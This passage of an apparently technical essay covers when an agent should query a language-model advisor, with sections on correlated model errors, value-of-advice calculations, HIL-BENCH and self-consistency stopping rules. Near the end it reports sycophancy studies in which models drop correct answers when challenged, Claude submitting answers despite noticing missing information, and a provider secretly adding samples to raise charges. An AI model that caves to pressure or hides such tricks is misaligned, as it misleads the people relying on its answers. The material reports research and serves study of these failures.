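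At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing independently among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% is therefore weak evidence that the models collectively know the answers, although Manrique and colleagues interpret it that way. The gap between it and the vote's 84.3% is also a poor measure of how much knowledge the vote misses because of correlated errors.

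When models erred on these questions, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, because a question that only one model gets wrong counts as perfect agreement unless researchers exclude it.

### Faulty questions and limited options

If the reference answer to a question is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. Noise in reference ratings likewise makes models' errors look more correlated. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared their ratings with a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human's had a correlation of about 0.65. But any misjudgement by the human affects both sets of differences, so the correlation would be 0.5 even if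 the human and the models were equally noisy and all their errors were independent.

Wrong reference answers inflate measured agreement most for accurate models, because these models make few real errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and every model gives the same correct answer to them. Two strong models are also both wrong on 50 other questions, and two weak models on 250. If each pair gives the same wrong answer to half of these other questions, the strong pair will appear to agree on 69% of its errors and the weak pair on 55%. This effect could explain some of the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and agreement. They also note that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, which would make more accurate models more likely to choose those answers.

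Manrique and colleagues examined their ten hardest questions, each of which at most one model answered correctly. Five of the ten were arguably faulty. Two depended on a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, one turned on a disputed doctrine, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". These five questions account for about 6% of all the wrong answers in the test, but for three to five of the best model's 29 wrong answers.

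Ambiguity explains only part of the correlation among Kohli's judges. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.67 independent ones (ρ = 0.30 instead of 0.39). Kohli also estimated that ten randomly chosen people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people (ρ between 0.08 and 0.16). People labeled the same ambiguous items, so ambiguity alone probably accounts for less than half of the correlation between the models.

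Wrong answers match less often on open questions than on multiple choice, but the small number of options seems to explain little of the difference. In Althoubi's tests, two wrong answers from the same Qwen3 model matched 10% to 26% of the time on AIME competition problems, compared with 61% to 77% on a set of four-option science questions. On ten-option questions they matched 59% to 77% of the time, almost the same as with four options, although random errors would match 33% of the time with four options and only 11% with ten. Multiple choice probably produces more matches because question writers include a wrong answer designed to be attractive.

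Some agreement also comes from an option's position in the list. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. An agent that always presents options in the same order may take a preference for option B to be a settled opinion.

Errors are probably less correlated between models than between repeated answers from one model. In the HuggingFace data, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers from different models matched 42% of the time, compared with 59% to 77% for a single model in Althoubi's tests. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models. Tan and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

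That 9.6% is compatible with the 60% on Helm because the 60% covers only cases in which both models were wrong, while the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model got right. If Llama got 40% of the questions wrong, repeated the same wrong answer on half of those, and Qwen gave that answer on half of the repeated ones, the overlap would be 10%. A second model can therefore correct many of an advisor's persistent errors even if the two often agree when both are wrong.

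### Where shared errors come from

A shared origin explains the most extreme correlations. On Helm, two Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both erred; Meta built one of them by adding vision to a text model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. An agent therefore can't rely on brand names to tell whether two advisors are separate.

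Belonging to the same model family can't explain most of the correlation, though. Among Kohli's judges, the average ρ was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability more than by developer, but they measured how often models chose the same option, so accurate models would have grouped together even if their errors differed.

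A more general explanation is that models learn the same misconceptions from similar documents. Tan and colleagues suggest this as a cause of self-consistent errors, along with biases that developers introduce in later training, but they tested neither. A test would require models trained on documents that differ in known ways.

All nine of Kohli's judges got the same 51 items wrong. In about half of those errors, they called two sentences contradictory when they weren't, though only 16.5% of all the items were labelled contradictory. The judges evidently shared a bias towards that answer as well as gaps in their knowledge. In the Colombian test, models tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above", choosing a specific and plausible option instead.

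### What lowers the correlation

Kohli varied the conditions under which the nine judges worked. The table compares average values of ρ on the same 1,000 items.

| Change | ρ before | ρ after |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | 0.391 | 0.394 |
| Reverse the order of the labels | 0.391 | 0.399 |
| Raise the temperature from 0 to 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.393 |
| Ask the judges to reason step by step | 0.391 | 0.456 |
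| Replace the average pair of judges with the least correlated pair | 0.391 | 0.161 |

The first three changes had almost no effect on the correlation between different models' errors. They would probably matter more to an agent with a single advisor, since a higher temperature makes one model's answers vary. Step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates a single model's errors on fewer wrong answers.

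The choice of models mattered far more. The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, is worth 1.72 independent judges, while all nine models together are worth 2.18. An agent could therefore get most of the panel's independence by asking only two models. To find such a pair, it would need a set of questions with known answers, and the lowest of the 36 measured correlations is likely to be somewhat lower than that pair's true correlation. Choosing models for accuracy can reduce independence. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, they were worth 1.93 independent judges, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven.

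An agent with only one advisor can try changing how the advisor generates answers. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* compares two procedures for producing candidate plans. With GPT-4o-mini, the two procedures produced considerably different plans. A wrong plan won the vote under one procedure on 22 tasks, and the same plan won under the other on only 5 of them. With Qwen3.5-9B, the procedures performed more alike, and the same wrong plan won on 14 of 15 tasks. A new procedure seems to help only if it leads the advisor to different candidates, which the agent can check by comparing the candidates, without knowing which is right.

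## Deciding whether to ask the advisor

A less correlated advisor gives more informative answers, but the agent still has to judge whether a particular decision is worth a query. Since an answer helps only if it can change the decision, the agent can go through the possible answers, work out what it would do after each one, and compare the average result with its fallback action:

value of advice = Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(action after answer *y*) − *V*(fallback action)

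Here *p*(*y*) is the chance that the advisor gives answer *y*, and *V* is the value the agent expects from an action, given what it knows at that point. An agent that interprets answers correctly never loses by hearing one, because it can always keep its fallback, so its only reason not to ask is the price.

### What an answer can be worth

The chance that the fallback is wrong limits what any advisor can add. On the $10 decision considered earlier, a perfect advisor is worth $3 if the fallback is right 70% of the time, but 10 cents if it is right 99% of the time. In the second case, the agent shouldn't pay any advisor 20 cents for an answer.

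An advisor that is less accurate than the fallback can still be worth asking if the agent can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Suppose the fallback is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the advisor 80%, but the advisor is 95% confident in half its answers and 65% confident in the rest, and both confidence levels match its actual accuracy. The agent can then follow the advisor's confident answers and use the fallback for the rest, which raises its accuracy to 92.5%. The improvement is worth 25 cents, just above the price of asking.

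The agent's own mistakes may also coincide with the advisor's. On a yes-or-no question, this overlap affects how often the advice changes the agent's answer but not what the advice is worth, which is still $1 if the fallback is right 70% of the time and the advisor 80%. With independent mistakes, the two disagree on 38% of questions. If the agent also gets wrong everything that the advisor gets wrong, they disagree on only 10%, and the advisor is right whenever they disagree. An agent that could foresee the disagreements would then get the full benefit by paying for only those 10% of queries.

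Correlation across the advisor's answers to different questions has a larger effect. With the advisor that knows 80% of programming libraries well and has outdated knowledge of the rest, asking about a library the agent hasn't used before is worth $1 per question. If the agent checks one answer and finds it right, the probability that other answers about that library are right rises to 91%, and asking is worth about $2.10. If the checked answer is wrong, the probability falls to 35% and asking is worth nothing (even doing the opposite of what the advisor says would be right only 65% of the time). Since 80% of checks find a right answer, each later question about the library is worth $1.70 on average, about 70 cents more than without the check.

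### Why being unsure is a poor trigger

Asking is worthwhile when the agent may well be about to make a serious mistake. A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent is unsure, but an unfamiliar situation may leave no doubt about the best action. Even when the agent doesn't know which action is best, the choice may matter little. Suppose a learning program reaches a junction where it knows that the values of the two directions are within 0.01 of each other but not which is better. The simpler rule could trigger a query there, though the answer would gain the program at most 0.01.

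Researchers studied these two conditions separately before language models became advisors. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a trained program taught a beginner by suggesting actions, up to a fixed number of suggestions. The teacher, not the learner, decided when to give them. In one version, it gave all its advice at the start. In another, it saved its advice for important situations, where it estimated a large gap between the best action and the worst. In a third, the learner announced its next move, and the teacher gave advice only if the situation was important and the move was wrong.

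In the game Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. When teacher and learner were of the same kind, saving advice for important situations worked slightly better than giving it all early, and saving it for important mistakes worked better still. When the learner didn't announce its moves, the teacher could often predict them well enough to get much of the benefit. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten definitions of "important" for each pair and reported the best. Their teacher had also finished learning, so it had good estimates of how bad each mistake would be. A learner that must decide when to ask doesn't have those estimates yet.

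Later work moved the decision towards the learner. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes systems in which teacher and learner decide jointly, and others in which the learner is trained to decide when to ask for advice. When2Ask (Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models by learning when to ask one for guidance.

### Working out the gain before asking

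The controller that Shihab and colleagues built directly estimates the value of advice before the agent asks for it. It first works out what the learner would do without asking. Then, from the answers it has already received, it predicts which answers the advisor might give and how likely each one is, including a reply that it can't turn into an action.

For each possible answer, the controller works out what the learner would actually do. The learner would follow a suggestion only if the suggested action passed the certificate and looked at least as good as the fallback. Otherwise it would take the fallback. The controller averages the gains over all the answers, subtracts an error margin β, and compares the result with the price *c*:

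estimated value = Σ *p*(*y*) × *Q*(action after answer *y*) − *Q*(action without asking)

ask if estimated value − β ≥ *c*

*Q* is the learner's estimate of the reward that would follow an action, averaged over several versions of the estimate to allow for uncertainty. The controller also stops asking when its budget of calls runs out.

As an illustration, suppose the learner is about to go forward.

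| Possible answer | Chance | What the learner would do | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 0.60 | Go left | 0.08 |
| "Forward" | 0.25 | Go forward, as planned | 0 |
| "Right" | 0.10 | Reject the advice and go forward | 0 |
| Unreadable reply | 0.05 | Go forward | 0 |

Only the answer "left" would change the learner's action, so the estimated value of asking is 0.60 × 0.08, or 0.048. Subtracting the margin of 0.02 leaves 0.028, which exceeds the 0.01 penalty for asking, so the learner should ask. It should stop asking if the chance of hearing "left" falls below 37.5%, or if going left would fail the certificate. In the second case, the advisor might be right, but the learner would incur the penalty for an answer it was going to reject.

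A simpler controller could score the suggestion itself and ignore the possibility of rejection. Shihab and colleagues compared this controller with one that accounts for rejection, using a small artificial problem where they knew the best actions. With the same number of calls, accounting for rejection cut the rate at which the learner accepted unsafe advice from 20.1% to 9.3%.

The margin guards against errors in the estimates, because a controller that buys whatever looks valuable tends to buy advice it has overestimated. If the true value is always within β of the estimate, the rule never buys advice worth less than its price. It can still pass up good advice, but each missed purchase loses less than 2β. In the example, a skipped answer could have been worth almost 0.05, a loss of nearly 0.04 after the price. Shihab and colleagues prove this for purchases considered one at a time, so the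 result doesn't cover a learner that uses its last call too early. In their main experiments, a margin wide enough to meet the condition on β was so wide that the controller never asked. The gains they report come from a much narrower margin set from measured errors.

The formula also depends on whether the learner treats an answer as evidence. In the main experiments, the language model's answer was only a suggestion, so hearing "left" did not change the learner's estimate of what going left would earn. By its own estimates, such a learner can gain from advice only if the answer would change its later steps or if it was about to take an action other than the one it rates highest, perhaps because it was trying something at random. A learner that knows how reliable the advisor is can instead raise its estimate for "left" when the advisor recommends it.

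Shihab and colleagues compared these two ways of using advice on another artificial problem, where they knew how likely the advisor was to give each answer. The learner earned 0.457 without asking, 0.566 when it treated 12 answers as suggestions, and 0.620 when it also updated its beliefs. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. When the learner used a faulty shortcut that predicted the answers but did not work out what each would imply, it never asked.

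### What the controller gained in practice

The main test used two tasks from BabyAI, the simulated grid worlds in which always following advice did worse than never asking. In each of 20 runs, the learner practised for 60 episodes of up to 64 steps. The table gives the average reward per episode and the total number of calls when the advisor was the smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

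| When the learner asked | Reward, GoToObj | Calls | Reward, GoToLocal | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| At nearly every step | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When it was uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the estimated value exceeded the price | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| The same, after subtracting the margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

On GoToObj, where the learner has to walk to an object, the full controller earned 0.029 more than a learner that never asked (95% interval ±0.016). A 7-billion-parameter advisor gave almost the same result, 0.123 with 82 calls. Asking when uncertain used several times as many calls and did slightly worse than never asking.

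On GoToLocal, a second navigation task, the controller gained nothing with either advisor. It still made about 60 calls, so it failed to detect that the advice was not helping. Across both tasks, its advantage was 0.011 ± 0.015, which could be due to chance.

Shihab and colleagues then tested whether the controller picked good moments to ask or only asked a sensible number of times. They gave other learners the same number of calls, to be used either at random or as early as possible. In one such test, on GoToObj with the smaller advisor, the controller earned 0.116, learners that called early earned 0.106 and learners that called at random earned 0.097. The controller's advantage over early calling was 0.010 ± 0.018, and no test on either task or with either advisor showed a clear one. The intervals are wide enough that a useful advantage could still exist.

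Early queries probably did well because advice helps a learner most when it knows least. In a longer run of 500 episodes, the controller's lead over never asking shrank to 0.016 ± 0.022. Unlike Torrey and Taylor's teacher, the controller also had to judge each situation using the learner's own unfinished estimates. When Shihab and colleagues replaced the learned predictions of the advisor's answers with equal probabilities for every answer, the reward didn't change measurably. On an artificial problem where they could calculate the true value of each query, the controller chose well. It gained 0.027 ± 0.007 with about one query every eight episodes, while a learner that always took advice made almost eight queries per episode. The method seems sound when its estimates are good, but a beginner's estimates usually aren't.

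The learners that asked early had an advantage of their own, because they copied the number of calls from the controller, while someone using a fixed schedule has to choose it. Across five BabyAI tasks with the smaller advisor, the best fixed number ranged from 50 to 150 calls, and the controller did about as well as the best schedule on each without any tuning. When Shihab and colleagues chose a fixed number using four tasks and applied it to the fifth, it fell 0.0078 short of the best schedule on average. The controller matched the best schedule with the smaller advisor and fell 0.0017 short with the larger one. These differences are small and have no uncertainty intervals, and the controller asked too often on the tasks where advice helped least.

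The price had a clearer effect. Shihab and colleagues ran the learner again at six prices, measured in the same units as the reward.

| Price per call | 0 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per episode, GoToObj | 4.16 | 1.73 | 1.45 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Calls per episode, GoToLocal | 4.02 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Reward before costs, GoToObj | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.093 |

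Even when advice was free, the learner asked only about four times per episode, because it expected few answers to change its action by more than the margin. In a separate test, a rule based on uncertainty made 57.4 calls per episode at every price from 0.01 to 0.10. Uncertainty doesn't depend on the price, so such a rule can't adjust to a price change unless someone changes its threshold.

All of this evidence comes from one preprint, which used two small advisors from an old model family on simple navigation tasks. A better advisor would presumably make more queries worthwhile, though going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made little difference here. The results support using a price to control how often an agent asks, but they don't yet show that estimating the value of each answer works better than making a modest number of calls early.

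### Limiting missed chances instead of setting a price

Many agents can't measure the burden of asking in the same units as the benefit. For example, it is hard to say how many correct diagnoses would justify interrupting a doctor's work. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the user choose how often the agent may fail to ask when it needs help. The agent then asks as rarely as it can within that limit.

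In Kiyani and colleagues' method, the agent first drafts an answer. The value of support is the probability that help would materially improve that draft. For a question with a checkable answer, an improvement normally means that the draft is wrong and the supported answer would be right. Of the tasks on which support would have helped, the missed-support error is the share that the agent did alone. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a fixed threshold.

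Suppose support would help on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the user accepts missing 10% of those.

| Tasks | Value of support | Tasks on which support would help |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 200 | 15% | 30 |
| 700 | 1.4% | 10 |

The agent should ask on the first 300 tasks and skip the other 700, where it misses ten chances for an improvement. It would make the same choice if each query cost 20 cents and each improvement were worth $10, since asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an improvement exceeds 2%. At $2 per query, the break-even chance would be 20%, so the agent should ask only on the first 100 tasks, but it would miss 40% of the useful support. A limit on missed support therefore implies a price, and a user who chooses a strict limit may be accepting a very high price.

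In practice the agent doesn't know the value of support, so it estimates it with a score and asks when the score is above a threshold. It finds out whether support would have helped only when it asks, so an agent whose threshold is too high would never discover that it should ask more often. Kiyani and colleagues solve this by having the agent also ask on a small random share of the tasks that score below the threshold.

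Suppose the agent asks by chance on 5% of tasks below the threshold, and the user accepts missing 10% of useful support. When support helps on a task above the threshold, the method raises the threshold very slightly. When support helps on a task below it, the method lowers it 170 times as far, because the agent sees only one in 20 of these cases and the user accepts some misses. Out of 1,000 tasks on which support would help, the increases and decreases balance when about 105 are below the threshold. The agent asks on about five of these by chance and misses the other 100, which is the accepted 10%.

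This keeps the missed-support error within the limit without assuming anything about where the tasks come from, so the guarantee holds even if the tasks change over time or the score is poor. With a poor score, the agent has to ask more often to stay within the limit, which costs more money. The method can also train the score on the results of each query, which reduces unnecessary queries.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. On all four, their best version led to far fewer requests for support than letting the model decide, with about as many missed chances to get useful support, or fewer.

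The method suits a reliable helper better than a fallible advisor, because its definition of value doesn't count the harm that bad advice does. Suppose two advisors each correct the agent's draft on 30% of tasks, but one of them also replaces a right draft with a wrong one on another 25%. Both have a value of support of 30%. But if the agent always follows the advice, it gains 30 percentage points of accuracy from the first advisor and only five from the second. Shihab and colleagues' value of advice would reflect this difference.

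Kiyani and colleagues also suggest that the agent can treat any change to its draft as an improvement when its support is reliable. This would be a serious mistake with an advisor prone to persistent errors. Each time the advisor talked the agent out of a right answer, the method would count the change as an improvement, and training would raise the score of similar tasks. The agent would then ask more often on the questions where the advisor misleads it.

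### When language-model agents ask

Most language-model agents have no separate controller, so the model itself decides when to ask. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues measured how well models do this. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing tests and created three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing facts, such as how short a stop had to be in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. An agent could fill a gap only by asking a simulated human. If the question was about one of the gaps, the simulated human gave the missing information. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant.

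The agent couldn't avoid this by asking everything at the start, because most gaps become visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in a database task when it had only the task's description, and 61% when it had access to the database. Spending all the queries early worked well enough in BabyAI, but there the learner knew least at the start.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for some of it. The last two columns give the share of gaps the model asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant.

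| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
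| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly different best scores, 38% on database tasks and 12% on software. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking.

The fall in solved tasks makes the models' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, would find all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but it is still low. On software tasks, every model asked about fewer than 40% of the gaps.

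Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, so being able to ask hardly changed how they failed. Gemini changed most on database tasks, where it finished its work more often once it could ask, though many of its questions were too broad. Claude often noticed that it was stuck. On database tasks where it had nobody to ask, its reasoning acknowledged the problem and it submitted an answer anyway in 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to not doing what the user wanted. The share was still about 40% when it could ask, so noticing a gap often didn't lead to a question.

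A trigger based on uncertainty would therefore fail in different ways for different models. It can't help a model that is confidently wrong, and a model that already detects when it is stuck needs an incentive to ask the advisor.

Training can provide one. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. Under these two terms alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A further reward for the share of gaps found encouraged more questions. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa. In the best case, a combined score for finding gaps and asking relevant questions rose from 18% to 46%, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

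The benchmark leaves out two parts of the agent's problem. Every task requires several questions, so the benchmark can't show whether a model refrains from asking when it should. The simulated human also never gives a wrong answer to a relevant question, so the agent can safely follow the answers it gets. The benchmark's design probably explains part of the contrast with the results of Kiyani and colleagues, where a model left to itself asked too often. Support wouldn't have helped on many of their tasks, and the agent could usually see from the start what help was available.

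Developers who use Claude Code also rely on the model to decide when to consult the advisor. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude tends to consult the stronger model before it commits to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before it declares a task done. No setting forces a consultation or limits how many there are, though a user can ask for more or fewer in the instructions. Anthropic recommends the advisor for long tasks in which most steps are routine but the outcome depends on the quality of the plan, and expects less benefit on short tasks, where there is little to plan. This fits the idea of asking where a mistake would do serious damage, but the documentation doesn't describe any comparison of the expected gain with the price, and it reports no measurements of how well Claude times its requests.

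That price rises during a task. The advisor rereads the whole conversation at each call, and Anthropic charges for all of it, so the reading costs about ten times as much after 200,000 words of work as after 20,000. A question about the plan is cheapest at the start, when a bad plan would also waste the most work. A final check costs the most, and by then the agent may be able to test the program by running it.

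## Deciding whether to ask again

Once the agent has an answer, it can act on that answer instead of asking again. Suppose the learner in the earlier example has stored the advisor's suggestion and estimates a 95% chance of hearing the same one again. The same reply would not change its decision, but a different reply would improve the decision by 0.08. Asking again is then worth 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.004, which is less than half of the 0.01 deducted for each query. With these values, a repeated query is worthwhile only if the chance of a different reply is above 12.5%.

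The agent can therefore use the rule for requesting a first answer to decide when to stop requesting repeats, as long as it can predict them. Shihab and colleagues write that when a wrong advisor's errors are correlated, their controller's "predictor should suppress repeats". The predictor learns only from replies the agent has already received, so it needs to generalise from few examples. They tested this on a simulated chain of 24 situations, where the advisor was 90% reliable in half of them and 10% reliable in the rest, with a visible feature distinguishing the two halves. When allowed 12 queries, the agent settled 8.8 decisions correctly on average with a predictor that used the feature. It settled about 5.5 with a predictor that kept a separate record for each situation, no more than with one that gave every reply the same probability. With separate records, the agent has to use a query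 on a situation to learn whether it was worth querying.

It is still unknown whether such a predictor would suppress repeats from a real language model. Shihab and colleagues describe a test that follows a wrong answer with an identical prompt, a paraphrase, or a "repair" prompt with added context, but they report no results for these prompts with a real model. Their one result on correlated errors comes from a simulated advisor. A certificate blocked much of its bad advice but did not reduce the number of queries, since the learner made 400 calls with or without it.

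### Why disagreement is worth paying for

An agent should sometimes ask twice even if it expects to hear the same answer, but in some cases no number of matching answers justifies acting. The partly persistent advisor is right 80% of the time and repeats its answer on 75% of questions. If acting on a right answer earns 1, acting on a wrong one loses 5, and abstaining earns 0, then acting on an answer with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average. This is better than abstaining only if *p* is above 83.3%. After one answer *p* is 80%, and it never exceeds 82.7% after any number of unanimous answers, so the agent should abstain however many matching answers it has.

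A second query can still be worthwhile because the two answers might differ. They differ only 8% of the time, and when they do, the agent's confidence in its first answer falls from 80% to 50%. But the disagreement also shows that the advisor is drawing a fresh answer each time it gets this question, so each further answer is independent evidence. If the agent keeps asking until one answer leads by two, that answer is right 94.1% of the time, and acting on it earns 0.647 on average.

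A simple rule is to ask a second time, abstain if the answers match, and otherwise continue until one leads by two. Starting from a tie, the agent needs 2.94 more queries on average to reach a lead of two. The rule breaks even at the price where its expected gain equals its expected cost:

break-even price = 0.08 × 0.647/(1 + 0.08 × 2.94) = 0.042

If the advisor never repeated itself, the agent would always reach a lead of two, after an average of 1.94 more queries. The break-even price per query would then be 0.647/1.94, or 0.33.

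The agent can raise both break-even prices by changing when it stops asking. With the partly persistent advisor, waiting until one answer leads by three raises the break-even price to 0.052. With independent answers, an agent that faces a high price should give up if the second answer differs from the first, which raises the break-even price to 0.44. The break-even price with the partly persistent advisor is still about an eighth of the price with independent answers.

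If the first two answers match, the agent becomes more confident, and a third answer has only a 4.3% chance of differing, so the agent should ask again only if the price is below about 0.034. It has more reason to ask after a mismatch, which leaves it less confident.

All of this assumes the advisor is equally accurate on both kinds of question. If it is right 90% of the time on questions where it repeats itself and 50% on the rest, two matching answers are right 84.3% of the time, which is enough to act on. After a mismatch, asking again doesn't help, because the advisor is only guessing. The agent should then do the reverse, acting on a match and abstaining on a mismatch. To choose between the two rules, it needs a record of how often matching answers were wrong.

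### Methods that stop when the answers agree

Sampling a model several times and taking the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency, is a standard way to improve accuracy. To save money, many systems stop sampling once the answers agree. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) formalizes two such rules. The first, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the counts of the two most common answers so far to estimate the probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. If the first *n* answers all match, this estimate is 1 − 1/2^(*n*+1), so a program with a 95% threshold stops after four. The second rule limits the chance of choosing an answer that isn't the model's most common one. With two possible answers and a 5% limit, it stops after eight matching answers.

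Both rules assume that the samples are independent draws from the model's distribution of answers. A persistent error doesn't violate this assumption. A model that gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time is still drawing independently, and the rules correctly identify this wrong answer as its most common one. With the partly persistent advisor, the first rule stops after four matching answers with 96.9% confidence that the leading answer is the most common one, but that answer is right only 82.4% of the time.

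A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that even a vote over unlimited answers fails on questions where a single answer is more likely to be wrong than right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that requiring unanimity can weaken the evidence in votes on whether to accept a proposal. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and an advisor approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Its repeated verdicts on a good proposal are independent, but it gives a bad proposal the same verdict every time. One approval raises the chance that the proposal is good from 50% to 80%. Five approvals out of five raise it to only 62%, because a good proposal gets all five 33% of the time and a bad one 20%.

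*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that Aggarwal and colleagues' rule used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. In *CGES*, Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) also used the model's confidence in each answer, and cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 while staying within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote's accuracy. But the full vote makes the same persistent errors, so these comparisons show only that the extra samples were redundant. Confidence would expose persistent errors if it were lower on them, but in tests by Tan and colleagues, the probability a model gave its own words was close to useless for detecting them.

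*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules whose guarantees hold no matter when the program stops. They certify that an answer has an absolute majority or is the model's single most common answer, so they have the same limit.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a model voted repeatedly on each small step until one answer led by a fixed margin. If each vote on a two-way choice is independently right 99% of the time, the first answer to lead by three votes is wrong about once in 970,000 choices, and each extra vote in the margin makes errors 99 times rarer. The required margin therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

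*LEAD* (2026) applied the same kind of voting to a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which a few steps are much harder than the rest. On those steps the model kept converging on the same wrong move, and more votes didn't help. A method that also looked ahead to later moves did better.

Developers also use agreement to cut short a single chain of reasoning. A program repeatedly asks a model for its current answer while it is still working, and stops the model once the answers match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 rules of this kind on two models and three benchmarks. None met all three standards for safety and savings that the researchers had set in advance. One rule saved 32% of the text, but one in nine of its stops came at an answer that the model abandoned when allowed to continue. Most of those stops prevented a correction. A rule based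 on the model's confidence met all three standards, so stopping early can be safe with a better signal.

An agent that pays a provider to sample until the answers agree has another problem, because the provider earns more from longer runs. Suppose the rule stops when one answer leads by two, and the first two answers match. Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can secretly draw a third answer and, if it differs, report it as the second of three. The lead is then only one, so sampling continues and the agent pays for at least four answers instead of two. The trick needs a real disagreement, so it works best when the model's answers are split between two options and fails when the advisor is fully persistent.

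### Asking the advisor whether it is sure

Instead of repeating a question, the agent can challenge the answer. This helps only if the advisor changes wrong answers more readily than right ones, and models differ greatly in this. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" Gemini 3 Pro's right answers rose from 169 to 174, while GPT-5.2's fell from 133 to 67. GPT-5.2 must have abandoned at least 66 right answers, nearly half its total.

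How often a model changes its answer is a poor guide to whether a challenge will help, because some changes are corrections and in others the model just gives in. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared eleven frontier models' replies with and without a challenge. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any work. The wording of the challenge also mattered, as the models that yielded most to a bare challenge were not generally the ones that yielded most when the user asserted the opposite answer.

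In *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to change an answer when given a counterargument if they had hedged in their first reply. Replies that changed the answer contained about six times as many phrases such as "you are right" as replies that kept it. An agent could treat such phrases as a warning that the advisor is deferring to it, though the study found only an association.

Challenging the advisor also makes the stopping rule described above less reliable. Under that rule, a different second answer suggests that the advisor is producing a fresh answer each time, but an advisor asked "Are you sure?" may change its answer because it was challenged. To find out whether the advisor repeats itself, an agent should ask the same question in a new conversation.

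### Making the second query different

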